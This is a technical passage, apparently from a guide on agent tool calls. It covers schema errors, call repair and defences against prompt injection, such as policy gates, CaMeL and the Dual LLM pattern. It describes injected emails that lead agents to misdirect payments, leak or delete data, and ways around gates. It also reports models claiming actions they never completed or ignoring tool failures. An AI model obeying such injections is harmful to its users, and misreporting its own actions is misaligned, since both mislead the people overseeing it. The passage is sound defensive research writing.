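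$$\text{REPLY} = \text{FREE}\;\bigl(\text{CALL}\;(\text{newline}\;\text{CALL})^{*}\bigr)^{?}$$

FREE is text with no marker that opens a call. The star means "any number of times, including none", and the question mark makes everything in the large brackets optional, so a reply with no call is valid. Within a call, the grammar accepts only the names of available tools, and a stricter version also fixes each tool's parameter names and value types. The same idea works for an agent with an answer schema if the grammar accepts either a tool call or a JSON answer at each turn.

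This grammar doesn't let the model change its mind after it opens a call, because it then has to name a real tool. A tool that does nothing would give it a way out. Agents that choose a tool in a separate step need an explicit option of this kind anyway, preferably with a reason:

```json
{
  "reason": "The user asked how archiving works, not to archive anything.",
  "tool": "none"
}
```

The reason field comes first, as the reasoning field does in a call. Lee's experiments didn't include a reason field, so its effect on abstention still needs testing.

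*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), a study of models filling in forms they lacked the information to complete, offers some indirect support. In one test, the models saw a social media post and the number of replies, but not the text of the replies, and had to describe how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of its prose answers. When a schema required it to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, it invented one in all 40 trials. When every field also allowed an answer such as "insufficient evidence", it never invented one.

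In a second test, the form asked about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment in all 20 trials, but each time it wrote in the free-text quotation field that no quotation was available. Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the required fields and returned its own JSON object with a status and a reason, similar to the format above.

A model may not decline even when it is given a way to. In Usman's tests, nine open models with up to 26 billion parameters invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials when the schema allowed them to report insufficient evidence. Usman then enforced the schema on five of them, and in about 200 trials they never used that option for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. The same five had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so the schema was probably not the main cause. A developer can check for this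 problem by adding requests that no tool can meet to the test set and scoring them separately, because a combined score can rise with better tool selection even if the model declines less often when it should.

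## Handling malformed calls and valid calls that are wrong

When the mail assistant decides to act, its call can still be malformed or wrong. A missing bracket causes an immediate error, but an invitation to the wrong Anya goes out without one. In 2026, the strongest models rarely write calls that software can't read, but they still fill in wrong values, and a schema catches few of those. The developer also has to decide how the software should handle a broken call, because quietly repairing it can do more harm than returning an error.

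### Where a call can go wrong

Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sorted tool-use errors into seven types in *ToolScan* and wrote 150 test requests to count them. The table below arranges these types by the point at which a call fails, using the request to invite Anya for coffee as an example. It adds two failures that *ToolScan* doesn't list separately: choosing a real but unsuitable tool, from *CRITICTOOL* (2025), and ignoring a tool's result, from *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026).

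| Failure | Mail-assistant example | ToolScan type | Does constrained decoding remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | The assistant says it has invited Anya but never calls `send_mail` | Insufficient calls | No |
| Text that does not parse | The closing brace is missing | Invalid format | Yes, if the model finishes the call |
| Unknown tool | `send_email` instead of `send_mail` | Incorrect function name | Yes, but the model must then name a real tool |
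| Unknown field | `recipient` instead of `to` | Incorrect argument name | Yes |
| Missing required field | There is no `body` | Incorrect argument value | Yes, but the model may invent the content |
| Wrong type | `to` contains a list instead of text | Incorrect argument type | Yes |
| Wrong value | `to` contains another Anya's address | Incorrect argument value | Only if the schema excludes the value |
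| Unsuitable tool | The assistant archives Anya's last message | None | No |
| Needless repeat | Anya gets the same invitation twice | Repeated calls | No |
| Ignored result | `send_mail` reports a failure, but the assistant tells the user that the invitation went out | None | No |

Removing an error doesn't always make the call right. If the model was about to invent the name `send_email`, a mask will probably lead it to the tool it meant. But an invented name can also be a sign that no tool fits. Kokane and colleagues found that models invented more function names when requests included requirements unrelated to the available tools. When no tool fits, a mask can turn a harmless error into a wrong call, as in the earlier `delete_account` example.

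Counts of each type can also mislead, because one call can contain several errors and a scorer may stop at the first. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested models with fewer than two billion parameters and traced 588 of 658 failures to the step that extracts JSON from the reply, and only three to wrong values. The scorer recorded only the first error in each reply, so it never checked the values in those 588. Some of those replies would probably have failed a later check even with perfect formatting.

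### How often models skip or break calls

Small models often fail by writing no call at all. *When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) ran 1,980 invoice-matching tasks through a three-agent system. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 completed 13.9% of the tasks, the 14-billion version completed 96.6%, and the 32-billion version completed 100%, the same as GPT-4.1.

They then read 200 cases in which one of three small models had failed to start a tool properly. In about 68%, the model had replied in prose, for example by stating a payment amount instead of querying the database. In about 32%, it had written a malformed call, with a wrong tool name, invented fields or broken JSON. The sample left out calls that started properly but had wrong arguments, so it doesn't show how common those are.

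Constrained decoding alone could have fixed at most the malformed 32%. Forcing a call could also have prevented omissions in this system, because its workflow always needs the database. In an open conversation, forcing calls would cause the unwanted actions described in the previous section.

Larger models skip calls too. Soni gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a tool, and they made no valid call in 12% to 29% of tasks, counting both omitted and malformed calls. To test whether models used the results they received, Soni had each tool return a value different from the one a model would probably remember. Seventeen of the models ignored the result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks, Llama-3.1-70B in 11.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 30.4%. The 8B model made a valid call in only 79% of tasks, so it ignored nearly two in five of the results it received.

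When leading models write a tool call, they rarely get its format wrong. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on escape-room puzzles that required long chains of unfamiliar tools. Ten of the 11 models in its error analysis averaged 0.0 wrongly formatted calls per puzzle, to one decimal place, at every difficulty level. The exception, GPT-5, averaged up to 2.0. Missing required arguments were more common. On 20-step puzzles, they ranged from 0.3 per puzzle for Claude Opus 4.6 to 13.4 for MiniMax-M2, which made about 150 calls per puzzle.

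Newer models show a similar split in tests of written answers. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) collected 1,490 answers about laboratory procedures from each model. Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models never broke the required format, while Kimi K3 broke it 62 times and GLM 5.2 broke it 181 times.

Results for smaller open models vary widely. In *TOOLSPEC* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), four older models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote parseable calls at least 93.4% of the time. But in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), the newer gpt-oss-20b wrote malformed tool names in 17 of 24 runs. The tests used different software and tasks, so developers need to measure how often calls are malformed in their own setup.

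A call that parses can still return an error when it runs. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking tasks, found errors in 11.0% of terminal commands and 0.3% of file operations. Terminal commands are free text, which leaves more room for mistakes, but agents may also use them for harder work.

A call that returns no error can still be wrong. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of office email tasks, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 calls returned an error, but the model failed a much larger share of the tasks. For example, a search with the wrong filter returns the wrong messages without any error.

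### Where wrong values come from

Wrong values are now a larger problem than wrong formats in many tests. *Agent Seer* (2026) examined tool calls in machine-generated test scenarios and classified each faulty set of arguments by its worst problem, which was values in 223 records, format in 35, type in 31 and field names in 11.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when models extracted facts from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right, and the whole object was right 46.9% of the time. The scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong if the expected answer was "American".

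One cause of wrong values is missing information. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, took 600 runs from each of four models and altered the inputs in 15 ways. When they removed one argument's details from the user's request, the models supplied values that departed from the original task in 42% to 59% of runs. Models invented field names in fewer than 4% of runs under any of the changes. The researchers altered the inputs deliberately and tested older models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so these rates don't show how often the errors occur in normal use.

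Albayaydh and colleagues cite another study in which models also tended to make up missing values instead of asking for them. For example, if the user says "write to my landlord about the leak" and the assistant has no address, it should ask for one. If the `to` field is required, the assistant is more likely to invent an address unless it can reply in text or call a tool that asks the user a question.

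A mistake in the schema can also produce wrong values. When Xiong and colleagues gave arguments the wrong type in the tool's documentation, the models' values failed to match the tool's real requirements in 20% to 24% of runs. No other change produced a rate above 7.4%. Enforcing the schema can't prevent these errors, because the decoder would enforce the wrong type.

Some wrong values come from incomplete instructions. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on live web services that accepted only certain terms. When the tool's description listed only some of the terms, all 88 calls used one that the service didn't accept. When it listed all of them, 9 of 178 calls did. With the terms in an enum, 3 of 395 calls still contained a value outside it, so a validator was still necessary to catch the remaining errors.

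### A test in which every output was valid

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tests whether a valid format is enough for an agent that acts on its own output. In its test, OrderBench, a model takes orders for a restaurant with seven menu items. The model writes an object that contains a status (accepted, needs clarification or rejected for safety), the items, any allergies or dietary needs, a question for the customer if necessary, and its reasons.

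Each of the 300 orders has a fixed correct answer. The orders cover ten situations, with 30 orders each, including simple orders, allergies and dishes that aren't on the menu. Each of four open models processed every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider's strict mode on. Each cell below gives the result without strict mode, then with it.

| Model | Fits the schema | Exactly correct | Unsafe acceptance |
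|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

With strict mode on, all 1,200 outputs fitted the schema, but only 450 were correct. In 193 outputs (16%), the model accepted an order it should have stopped, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. The 16% figure understates the problem because many of the orders were harmless. In the 480 cases where the model should have refused or asked a question, it accepted an unsafe or impossible order 185 times (39%).

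The low correctness scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. An output had to match the expected object exactly, so leaving out a default size counted as an error. Qwen3-30B-A3B got only 40% of the simplest orders right, and may have misinterpreted a convention in the prompt rather than the customer's order. The unsafe acceptances are stronger evidence of the problem. Strict mode significantly reduced them in Llama and Gemma, but many remained.

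A tighter schema could have prevented some of the errors. Qwen3 accepted pineapple as an addition to a burger, which an enum of permitted additions would have ruled out, but the model might then have left out the pineapple instead of asking the customer. Another customer wanted avocado in only one of two vegan bowls, and Qwen3 put it in both. No practical schema can catch that error, because avocado in both bowls would be a valid order from someone else.

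*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* found a similar limit in a more technical task. The researchers asked 24 open models to write code for 395 requests to Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Without masks, an average of 13% of the programs were correct, and 31% called an address or method that the service didn't have. Masks built from each service's specification eliminated the invented addresses and raised the share of correct programs to 28%. When the prompt supplied the right address and left only the arguments, masks raised the share from 26% to 57%. These averages exclude models that produced no working code, which was more common without masks, so the figures with and without masks don't cover exactly the same models.

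The researchers also tried retrieval, which adds relevant pages of the service's documentation to the prompt. Retrieval alone raised the share of correct programs to 22%. Combining it with masks produced the best result for complete calls, 67% for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. But when the model only had to fill in arguments, the combination did worse on average than masks alone, because models added optional fields they had just read about. A mail assistant that reads about a `cc` field might add people to an email whom the user never mentioned.

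### Rejecting, retrying or repairing a call

If a call fails validation, the software can stop, return an error so the model can retry, or change the call until it passes. Retrying often works well. In Kokane and colleagues' tests, models completed more tasks when the error identified which name, field or type was wrong. Without that feedback, they often repeated the same mistake. In the NeurIPS study described earlier, validating and retrying also handled more schemas than constrained decoding.

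Models differ in how well they use an error message. Guo and colleagues told each model which of its arguments were right. On the easiest puzzles, when all the information they needed was already visible, the better models took fewer than two attempts to get a tool's arguments right, while GPT-5 took nearly five. Detailed error messages made no difference in Sigdel and Baral's pilot, but the pilot used a very small model.

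A useful error identifies the field and makes clear that nothing has happened yet:

```json
{
  "executed": false,
  "field": "to",
  "received": "Andre",
  "problem": "No contact has this name. Ask the user for an address."
}
```

If the message instead lists the valid addresses, the model could choose `andrea@example.com`, the same mistake a mask can cause. The second call would pass validation and go to the wrong person. *EmailBench* likewise cautions that a successful call after an error doesn't show that the agent has recovered the original task.

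Retrying is also riskier once a tool has started to run. If `send_mail` times out, the message may already have been sent, and a retry could send a duplicate. The application should check whether the message went out before trying again. It should also limit the number of attempts, since Kokane and colleagues saw small models get stuck repeating a failing call.

Silent repair can save many tasks when the intended call is clear. In one experiment, *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* ran off-schema calls as the original actions they stood for. With fully merged tools, this raised success by 38 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 24 for Qwen2.5-7B. With some other changes to the tools, rejecting the call and letting the model retry worked better, by 13 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 11 for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers knew which original action each call stood for because they had designed the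 altered tools, whereas an ordinary parser has to guess.

Besides sending half a message, the risk mentioned earlier, a bad repair can change the recipient. Suppose the model reaches its length limit while writing Bo's address, and the text ends like this:

```
{"body": "Your contract is attached.", "to": "bo@example.co
```

If the model reaches its length limit partway through an email address that should end in `.com`, adding a quotation mark and a brace can produce a valid call that sends the message to a stranger at a different domain. The application can't detect this error from the repaired call, so it has to check whether the model reached its length limit and discard the call if it did.

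A lenient parser can also run a call that appears in the model's output only as a rejected option. For example, the output might read, "I won't use `{"tool": "delete_account"}` because the user only wants to log out." A parser that runs the first JSON object it finds would delete the account. A strict parser accepts calls only in the designated place, so it would treat the sentence as ordinary text.

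Tools can also be too lenient. *SilentProbe* sent an undeclared field to five web services. One rejected it, and the other four ignored it and returned normal results. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to archive a shop's messages from before 2024, and the model adds an `older_than` field that `archive_mail` doesn't have. A tool that ignores the field archives every message from the shop. Setting `additionalProperties` to false and validating the call would prevent this.

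Strictness prevents some tasks from being completed, but the user can see a failed task and try again, whereas they may not notice a wrong action until much later, if at all. Li recommends stopping when a check fails, and asking for clarification instead of automatically repairing any field that matters for safety. The table applies that approach to the mail assistant.

| Problem | Suggested response |
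|---|---|
| A code fence surrounds one complete call and nothing else | Remove the fence, then validate the call |
| A number arrives as text, such as `"2"` | Convert it if only one reading is possible, and log the change |
| The tool or field does not exist | Return a specific error and allow a limited number of retries |
| The recipient is unknown or ambiguous | Ask the user |
| The text is cut off | Discard it and have the model write the whole call again |
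| The tool times out after starting | Find out whether the action happened before retrying |

### Parsing each call only once

Two programs can read the same JSON differently even if neither tries to repair it. The JSON standard, RFC 8259, recommends that each field name in an object be unique, but doesn't require it. It warns that the handling of duplicates is unpredictable. Many parsers keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return all the values. This call has two recipients:

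```json
{"to": "anya@example.com", "to": "bo@example.com", "body": "Coffee on Friday?"}
```

Suppose a tool call includes the recipient field twice, first with Anya's address and then with Bo's. If the program that checks recipients keeps the first value and the mail program keeps the last, the checker approves a message to Anya and the mail program sends it to Bo. A schema validator usually can't detect the duplicate because it examines the object after a parser has dropped one of the addresses. This is a practical risk because, as *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) points out, arguments often arrive as JSON text that every later component parses again.

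Large numbers can cause similar trouble. RFC 8259 notes that programs may disagree on the value of whole numbers beyond about nine quadrillion ($2^{53}$). If a message ID is larger than that, a program may round it and archive the wrong message. Storing IDs as text avoids this.

The application should therefore parse each call once, with a parser that rejects duplicate names, and validate the resulting object. It should then pass that same object to every later check and to the tool. If the tool runs on another machine, the application should generate new JSON from the validated object instead of forwarding the model's text.

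## Checking each call against rules before it runs

A gate can stop a harmful call even after an injected instruction has fooled the model, because the gate applies fixed rules and doesn't read the email that contained the instruction. But a rule about recipients works only if the gate can identify the recipient, which a typed call puts in a named field.

### One rule for three forms of the same action

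Suppose the mail assistant may write only to a known contact or to an address the user has given it. In Python, the rule is short:

```python
def check_send_mail(call, contacts, user_addresses):
    if call["to"] in contacts or call["to"] in user_addresses:
        return "allow"
    return "block"
```

`contacts` comes from the address book, and `user_addresses` contains every complete address in the user's own messages. The model's output must never add to either list. Otherwise, an email with injected instructions could make the assistant claim that the user had approved a new address.

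For the coffee invitation, the gate reads `anya@example.com` from the `to` field, finds it in the address book and allows the call. If an injected instruction replaces it with a thief's address, the gate blocks the call. It also blocks `"anya@example.com, thief@example.net"`, even though that string fits a schema that only requires text. A looser rule that only checked whether the field contained a known address would allow the message to go to both addresses.

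The assistant could send the same invitation with a shell command:

```
echo "Coffee on Friday?" | mail -s "Friday" anya@example.com
```

The gate now has to identify `mail` as a command that sends messages, the word after `-s` as the subject, and the last item as the recipient. Adding `-b thief@example.net` would send the thief a blind copy. The recipient could also be in a variable that has no value until the command runs, or the command could upload the text to a website without using `mail`. To apply the same rule reliably, the gate would need to interpret much of what a shell can do.

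In prose, the action might be "I'll write to Anya and ask about coffee on Friday." The gate has to decide whether this is a request to act or only a plan, and which Anya it refers to. The program that carries out the sentence must then interpret it the same way, or the gate will have approved a different action. It's safer for that program to turn the sentence into a typed call first and for the gate to check that call. None of the studies below compares gates across these three forms, so the case for typed calls rests on how the forms work, not on measured attack rates.

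### Command strings and code

Wrapping the shell command in a typed call, such as `run_command(command: string)`, doesn't help much, because the only argument is still free text, as with the `sql_query` tool described earlier. Limiting what the command can reach, for example by running it without network access, is more dependable than trying to recognise every dangerous command.

A developer can gate code actions more precisely by putting the check inside the functions that the code calls. When a script reaches `send_mail(to=recipient, body=text)`, Python has already evaluated `recipient`, so the gate can apply the same rule as before. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for several agent frameworks. The system also wraps two common Python libraries for web requests, which covers code that contacts a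 web service without using a tool, but not code that opens a raw network connection.

As with a script that hits an error partway through, a block can't undo the calls that have already run.

### How AgentDojo scores attacks

Most of the evidence on gates comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and personal tasks in simulated accounts. It has 97 user tasks in four suites: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in the chat program Slack, 20 in travel and 16 in banking. An attacked run pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a bill. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) used 629 such pairs, and Palumbo and colleagues used 949.

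AgentDojo reports the attack success rate and the agent's utility, which is the share of user tasks the agent completes. It usually scores an attack by checking the final state of the accounts, for example whether money reached the attacker. But for one Slack goal it checks which calls the agent attempted, and for one travel goal it checks whether the agent's reply recommends a particular hotel. For both of these goals, AgentDojo can count an attack as successful even if a gate blocked every harmful call.

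### Attempted and executed attacks

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a written policy into gate rules before deployment, and no model is involved in decisions at run time. One of its three banking rules, similar to the `send_mail` rule, allows money to go only to someone the user named or someone already in the account's transaction history.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate with two open models and gave two attack rates. The reported rate is AgentDojo's own score, and the executed rate counts only the scored successes in which a harmful call ran.

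| Suite | Model | Undefended | Gate, reported | Gate, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Banking | Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slack | Gemma 4 26B | 70.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slack | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Travel | Gemma 4 26B | 10.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Travel | Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| Workspace | Gemma 4 26B | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
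| Workspace | Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The largest gap between the two rates is for Llama on Slack. In all 11 scored successes there, the attacker wanted the agent to invite a new user, add that user to a channel and then remove them. The gate blocked all three calls every time, but Llama kept trying the next one, and AgentDojo counted the attempts as successes. Gemma never attempted all three, so the same gate got a perfect score with Gemma. On workspace, Llama's two scored successes were runs in which the conversation had exceeded the model's context.

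Palumbo and colleagues found the same scoring problem with GPT-4o. They ran each of the 949 pairs five times, for 4,745 attacked runs, under a strict policy that blocks consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted content. AgentDojo scored 69 runs (1.5%) as successful attacks, but no harmful call ran in any of them. In 23, the agent attempted the Slack calls and the gate blocked them all. In the other 46, the attacker's goal was the hotel recommendation, which required no tool call.

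The more permissive policy checks where each argument came from, and AgentDojo scored 80 of its runs as successful attacks. Forty were blocked Slack attempts, 36 were hotel recommendations and one was a malformed call that crashed the test software. The other three were actual hotel bookings. The user and the attacker had asked for the same dates, and the policy didn't check the user's price limit or preference for a high rating.

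The results don't show that either policy is safer. AgentDojo's score, where lower is safer, was 1.5% for the strict policy and 1.7% for the other. Leaving out the blocked attempts changes these to 1.0% and 0.8%. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

The executed rate can also make a gate look better than it is, because it leaves out harm that falls short of the attacker's exact goal. In 11 of Llama's 140 gated banking runs, the agent made payments that an injection had ordered, but to people already in the transaction history. These payments totaled $41,250 of the simulated user's money. In nine workspace runs, the gate blocked the email that would have leaked data but let the agent delete items as the attacker had ordered, including 37 emails. AgentDojo counted none of these runs as successful attacks.

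### What the schema and the policy each contribute

The gate uses the schema to find the recipient and the policy to decide whether that recipient is acceptable. An error in either can make the gate useless, as an earlier version of the *NOMOS* rules showed. One rule checked a field named `recipient`, but the system had attached it to tools without that field, including an email tool whose field is called `recipients`. As a result, the rule never blocked a call. With these rules, harmful calls ran in 14.3% of attacked runs on Slack, 2.1% on travel and 7.3% on workspace.

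The schema also made the mistake easy to detect. A program can compare the fields a rule reads with the fields each tool declares, without running the agent. Yu and colleagues added this check and replaced the broken rule with a broader one. On Slack, where nothing else changed, successful attacks with a harmful call fell from 15 in 105 runs to zero.

Shavit's results suggest that checking a call's arguments as well as its tool name stops more attacks but flags more harmless tasks. The system has a model plan the task from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted, and then checks each call against the plan. When it checked only the tool's name, attacks reached their harmful step in 9.6% of runs. Checking the arguments as well lowered this to 4.3%, but raised the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged call from 16.2% to 32.9%.

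*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a gate that ignores most argument values. The gate sorts tools into types such as "read" and "write", then checks whether a call's type fits the user's task and whether it forms a forbidden combination with earlier actions. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the test didn't depend on whether a model fell for an injection. Of 609 attacks, 18 succeeded.

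In 14 of the 18, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task. Twelve created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment. If the user has asked for an event, a gate that checks only the action's type can't distinguish the user's event from the attacker's. A rule that checks the arguments sometimes can. When a similar event got past the *NOMOS* gate, Yu and colleagues replayed the call against a rule that checked whether the user had named the event, and that rule blocked it.

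The other four attacks deleted files. They succeeded because the policy had no rule against combining reading with deleting, so more detailed tool-call arguments wouldn't have stopped them.

A good policy doesn't depend on a particular gate. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested a gate with a list of approved payees and noted that any fixed-rule system with the same list would have blocked the same calls.

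### What strict rules cost

Kodathala's payee list reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed and had little measurable benefit in a test of 20 banking pairs with Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. No attack succeeded against either model without the gate, so the gate could not lower the attack success rate, though it did block seven harmful calls that the models attempted under attack. When there was no attack, the gate reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models, because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. If one blocked payment accounts for the whole drop, there were only about five separate user tasks, so the 20-point figure is very rough.

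The *NOMOS* gate reduced utility much more on some suites than on others. With Gemma and no attack, utility fell from 90.5% to 14.3% on Slack and from 87.5% to 65.0% on workspace. It fell by 8.3 points on banking and 5.0 points on travel, drops small enough that they could be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the agent finds its targets. A banking customer usually names the payee or has paid them before. On Slack, a typical task is to open a link that a colleague posted, and the rules treat that link the same as an attacker's. The mail assistant would have the same problem if the user said "send the form back to the school" and the address appeared only in the school's letter.

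Asking the user to approve the address can recover some of these tasks. In Muruaga's tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, utility fell by 13.9 points when the gate refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval. The approval request should show the full address, because an attacker can use a name like "School Office".

Rules tuned to one set of tasks can also fail badly on another. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a model to draft rules from sample tasks and attacks, and people reviewed the drafts. On AgentDojo tests held back from that process, no attack succeeded with any of four models. But they also applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks. With no attack present, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed only 10% of tasks under those rules, compared with 60% under rules made for AgentDyn and 76.7%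 with no gate.

Developers can find some overly strict rules before deployment by testing them on logs of successful runs. In a test on customer service for a phone company, Yu and colleagues caught a rule this way that would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The written policy said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the generated rule blocked requests whenever a bill was overdue.

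### Comparison with tool filters and injection classifiers

A tool filter is a simpler alternative, in which a model reads the user's request and chooses which tools the agent may use for the whole task. An injection classifier instead tries to recognise malicious instructions in the text the agent reads. Shavit compared both with the plan-based gate on 76 AgentDojo tasks.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
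|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Injection classifier | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| Gate checking tools and arguments, with harmless lookups exempt | 4.3% | 48.7% to 61.4% |
| Gate that also checks the order of calls | 2.0% | 41.7% to 49.1% |

The tool filter did very well for such a simple method. The classifier stopped nearly as many attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it. The gates had lower attack success rates than either, though the margins of error for the 4.3% gate and the tool filter overlap.

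The figures for the gates are also estimates. Shavit applied the rules to old logs of GPT-4o instead of running the agent with the gate in place. This method assumes that a blocked attack never succeeds another way, which makes the gates look more secure. It also assumes that a blocked task always fails, which makes the gates appear to cause more failures. The lower end of each range counts any flagged call as a failed task, while the upper end counts only calls the gate blocked outright.

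The tool filter can also lower utility. On banking tasks with Gemma, Yu and colleagues found that it reduced utility from 79.2% to 58.3% and still let 11.8% of attacks succeed. Argument rules can address a basic weakness of the filter: once it allows `send_mail`, which the coffee invitation requires, the assistant can write to anyone.

Newer models may also need less protection from this attack. In Shavit's small live test with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded, even with no defence in place. A stronger or more carefully targeted attack might succeed, so this doesn't show that the model is safe without a gate.

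### What a gate can miss

The `send_mail` rule checks who receives a message but not what it contains. If an injected instruction makes the assistant send Anya the user's tax return, the gate allows the call because Anya is a contact. Checking the `body` field for sensitive words would catch only obvious cases.

Palumbo and colleagues address this by recording which messages and tool results could have influenced each call. Their system can then block an outgoing email that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. These checks can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 79.0% of tasks undefended, 57.3% under the policy that checked where arguments came from, and 32.2% under the strict policy. The next section covers another approach, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

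Muruaga's gate keeps a simpler record of which types of action the agent has already taken in the session. For example, it can forbid the agent from sending anything outside the company after reading private data. The gate blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks in InjecAgent, another benchmark. When Muruaga removed one forbidden combination from the policy, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. An attacker can get around the gate by having the agent read the data in one session and send it in another.

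The information behind a rule can be wrong too. Many mail programs add people to the address book automatically, so an attacker might become a "known contact" by exchanging one harmless message with the user. Yu and colleagues describe a similar risk in banking, where an attacker could send the user a small payment to appear in the transaction history. AgentDojo can't test this because its attacks only change text in existing records. In the system Zhang and colleagues built, a model fills in some of the facts the rules use, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A mistake by the model can make a fixed rule produce the wrong decision.

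A gate on tool calls also doesn't check what the agent tells the user. Instructions injected into an email could make the assistant tell the user that their bank wants them to phone a number that belongs to a thief. Like the hotel recommendation in AgentDojo, that attack needs no tool call.

A gate protects only the tools connected to it. Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools, so the calls never reached the gate. Developers should remove any tool that can bypass the gate, and keep passwords and access keys where the agent can't use them without the gate's approval.

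## Using data types to keep injected instructions out

Data types can help keep injected instructions out by restricting what reaches the model that chooses an agent's actions. If that model receives only a yes or a no about an email, the instruction hidden in the text never reaches it. A schema on the agent's output doesn't stop an attacker from hijacking the agent. If an instruction injected into an email gets the mail assistant to forward an invoice to a thief, the resulting `send_mail` call still has the recipient and body that the schema requires. A gate may later block the call, but only if one of its rules covers the case.

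### Hiding untrusted text behind variables

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

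Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1` and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model writes a reply that contains `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply to the user.

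The privileged model can pass `$VAR1` and `$VAR2` along but can't read their contents. An instruction in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't cause a tool call, because the only model that reads the email has no tools.

The privileged model also can't make any decision that depends on what the email says. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories and the controller passes on the answer after checking that it is one of them. Most of the later work on data types builds on that exception.

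### CaMeL and the origin of each value

A value can do harm as a tool-call argument even if the privileged model can't read it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document to that address, unable to see that it isn't Bob's.

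CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this flaw. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before either model has read anything untrusted. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which others. Each value carries tags, called capabilities, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a record of the value's sources and permitted readers. When the program reaches `send_email`, the interpreter checks the tags on the recipient's address. If the address came from the notes and isn't one the user already trusts, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

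The program can contain branches, such as "if Anya accepted, create an event", but only for possibilities that the model foresaw. That rules out many requests like "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". *Trident* (2026) describes a newer defence and includes a benchmark of 45 such tasks, called ReplanInject. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on untrusted content. With GPT-4.1, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed the user's task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

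### FIDES and labels that include a type

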